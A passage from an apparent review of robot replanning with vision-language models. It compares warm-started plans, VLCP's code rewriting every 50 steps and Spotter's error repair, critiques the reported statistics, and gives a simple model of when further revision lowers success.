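Most of these planners received their previous plan when they replanned, with a note of which steps had worked. Wang and colleagues call this warm-starting, and it mattered more than the horizon. At the half and short horizons, planners given their previous plan did better in 21 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 28 points in those 21. Some planners never completed a task without it.

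This is partly because the prompt then leaves out what the robot has already done. A photograph of three boxes in a basket does not show which went in first, yet the rules depend on the order. The notes on which steps had failed are also text feedback, so the 28 points measure the value of the plan and the notes together.

Reusing the previous plan can also preserve its mistakes. On YCB-MEDIUM, the first plans from GPT-4.1-mini obeyed all the ordering rules in only 10% of trials. The model removed a violation at 1.7% of opportunities when the prompt included the previous plan, compared with 16% when it didn't. Its success rate was 18% with the previous plan and 33% without it, although a gap of that size could be chance. Leaving out the previous plan also led the model to break rules that it had been obeying, at 11% of opportunities compared with 0.2%.

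### Rewriting the control code

Wang and colleagues' VLMs chose the steps, and separate software worked out how to move the arm. *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) revises the movements themselves. GPT-5.5 writes a short Python function that turns the state of the robot and the objects into joint movements, and a simulator calls it 50 times, once per step. GPT-5.5 then writes a new function using new images from two cameras, the positions of the arm and the objects, and its previous code. An attempt lasts up to 500 steps, which allows about ten versions.

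Within each block of 50 steps, the function can react to changing positions, but its logic stays the same. If it closes the gripper too high above an object, calling it again may repeat the error, while a new function can lower the hand first. In one attempt to pick up a chocolate pudding, GPT-5.5 wrote in its code that the gripper had closed "before the hand got low enough", and the next grasp worked.

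The researchers compared this with the same system when GPT-5.5 wrote only one function for the whole attempt. Each version tried each task once.

| Tasks | Number | Code written once | Code rewritten every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up single objects | 10 | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Kitchen scenes | 30 | 3.3% | 33.3% |
| Living-room scenes | 17 | 0% | 23.5% |
| All | 57 | 3.5% | 35.1% |

The totals are 2 successes and 20, a difference too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are separate only for the kitchens, although Naouali and colleagues state that they are separate in every group of tasks. By the method they name, the intervals for single objects overlap, at 2% to 40% and 31% to 83%, and so do those for the living rooms.

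The open-loop version may have had an unfair disadvantage. The prompt printed in the paper asks for code for only the next phase of the task, and each of its three worked examples covers a single phase, such as closing the gripper. If the open-loop version received the same prompt, it may often have written code for only the beginning of the task. Part of the tenfold gain would then come from writing code for the later phases rather than from correcting mistakes.

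The logs give more direct evidence of correction. In 55 of 75 pick-and-place attempts, the gripper closed near the object but failed to lift it. GPT-5.5's later code secured the object in 15 of those 55 (27.3%), typically three versions after the miss. The other 40 attempts ran out of steps. Naouali and colleagues put the open-loop recovery rate at zero "by construction", but the open-loop function received the object's position at every step, so it could have included an instruction to try again.

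They credit the camera images with revealing the failures, but they did not test the system without images, and they identified the failed grasps in their own analysis from positions alone. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of feedback for models that revise a robot program after it has run. Printed output and error messages helped most of the 12 models. Adding the camera image at every turn lowered success, while adding a separate VLM's written description of what had changed raised it further. Most of the models were from 2025, and GPT-5.5 may use images better.

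Revision can also wait until the attempt is over. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), a model rewrites the whole controller between attempts. This suits tasks the robot can restart, but not those where a failed attempt does permanent damage, such as breaking a mug.

### When another revision does harm

A simple model shows when more revision should help. Suppose each revision corrects a wrong plan with probability $c$ and spoils a right one with probability $e$. If $q_n$ is the chance that the plan is right after $n$ revisions, then

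$$q_{n+1} = q_n(1-e) + (1-q_n)\,c$$

If $c$ and $e$ stay constant, $q_n$ approaches $c/(c+e)$ from any starting value. With $c = 0.2$ and $e = 0.05$, the limit is 80%. Five revisions would raise a planner that starts at 50% to about 73%, but lower one that starts at 95% to about 84%. The tree search in *Reflective Planning* had too high an $e$, and so, apparently, did Llama's frequent replanning on CUBE-EASY.

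A robot is more likely to correct a failure when it has new information. In *Spotter*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped two learned controllers right after a failed grasp and gave each three more attempts. The controllers repaired fewer than one failure in ten. Giving them a VLM's description of the error barely helped, because controllers trained only on successful demonstrations rarely change their behaviour in response to such descriptions. When a perfect detector made the arm back away and try again, overall success rose by less than one percentage point.

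Spotter leaves the controller running while a small VLM checks its progress. If the small model flags a problem in two checks in a row, or if the gripper appears to be empty, a larger VLM reviews the recent history and can write a short repair, such as backing away and moving the gripper to the right. The larger model must also state what it expects to observe next. If that doesn't happen, its next repair must be of a different kind. On a real arm, Spotter raised the number of successes in 30 attempts from 16 to 25. In simulation, a single repair corrected only about 10% to 20% of the failures.

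Calling a VLM less often also saves time. On simulated two-armed tasks, Spotter and a system that queries GPT-6 Astra at every round both succeeded 56% of the time, but a successful run took 72 seconds with Spotter and 155 with the other system. With a weaker VLM, querying at every round gave a 42% success rate, worse than the 48% for the controller alone. VLCP's queries took a median of 18.8 seconds each, adding up to about three minutes per attempt. Such delays may be acceptable when objects are still but not when they are moving.

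*What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) reports that, in tests with moving objects, replanning more often did not by itself improve the performance of π0.5, a model that predicts its movements in short batches. Replanning more often uses fresher images, but it takes more computation and can make the arm's movement jerky where one batch meets the next.

Frequent replanning can still help a lot when each plan takes little compute and goes out of date quickly. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) tested a controller that uses a learned model of a block's motion, and no language model, to plan how to push it. The controller solved about 34 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, 17 when it replanned every four steps and 13 when it replanned every six. A pushed block can drift from its predicted path at every contact, so a plan may be wrong after a few steps. A high-level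 step such as "go to the cupboard" stays valid for longer, until something changes, such as the mug falling or somebody shutting the door.
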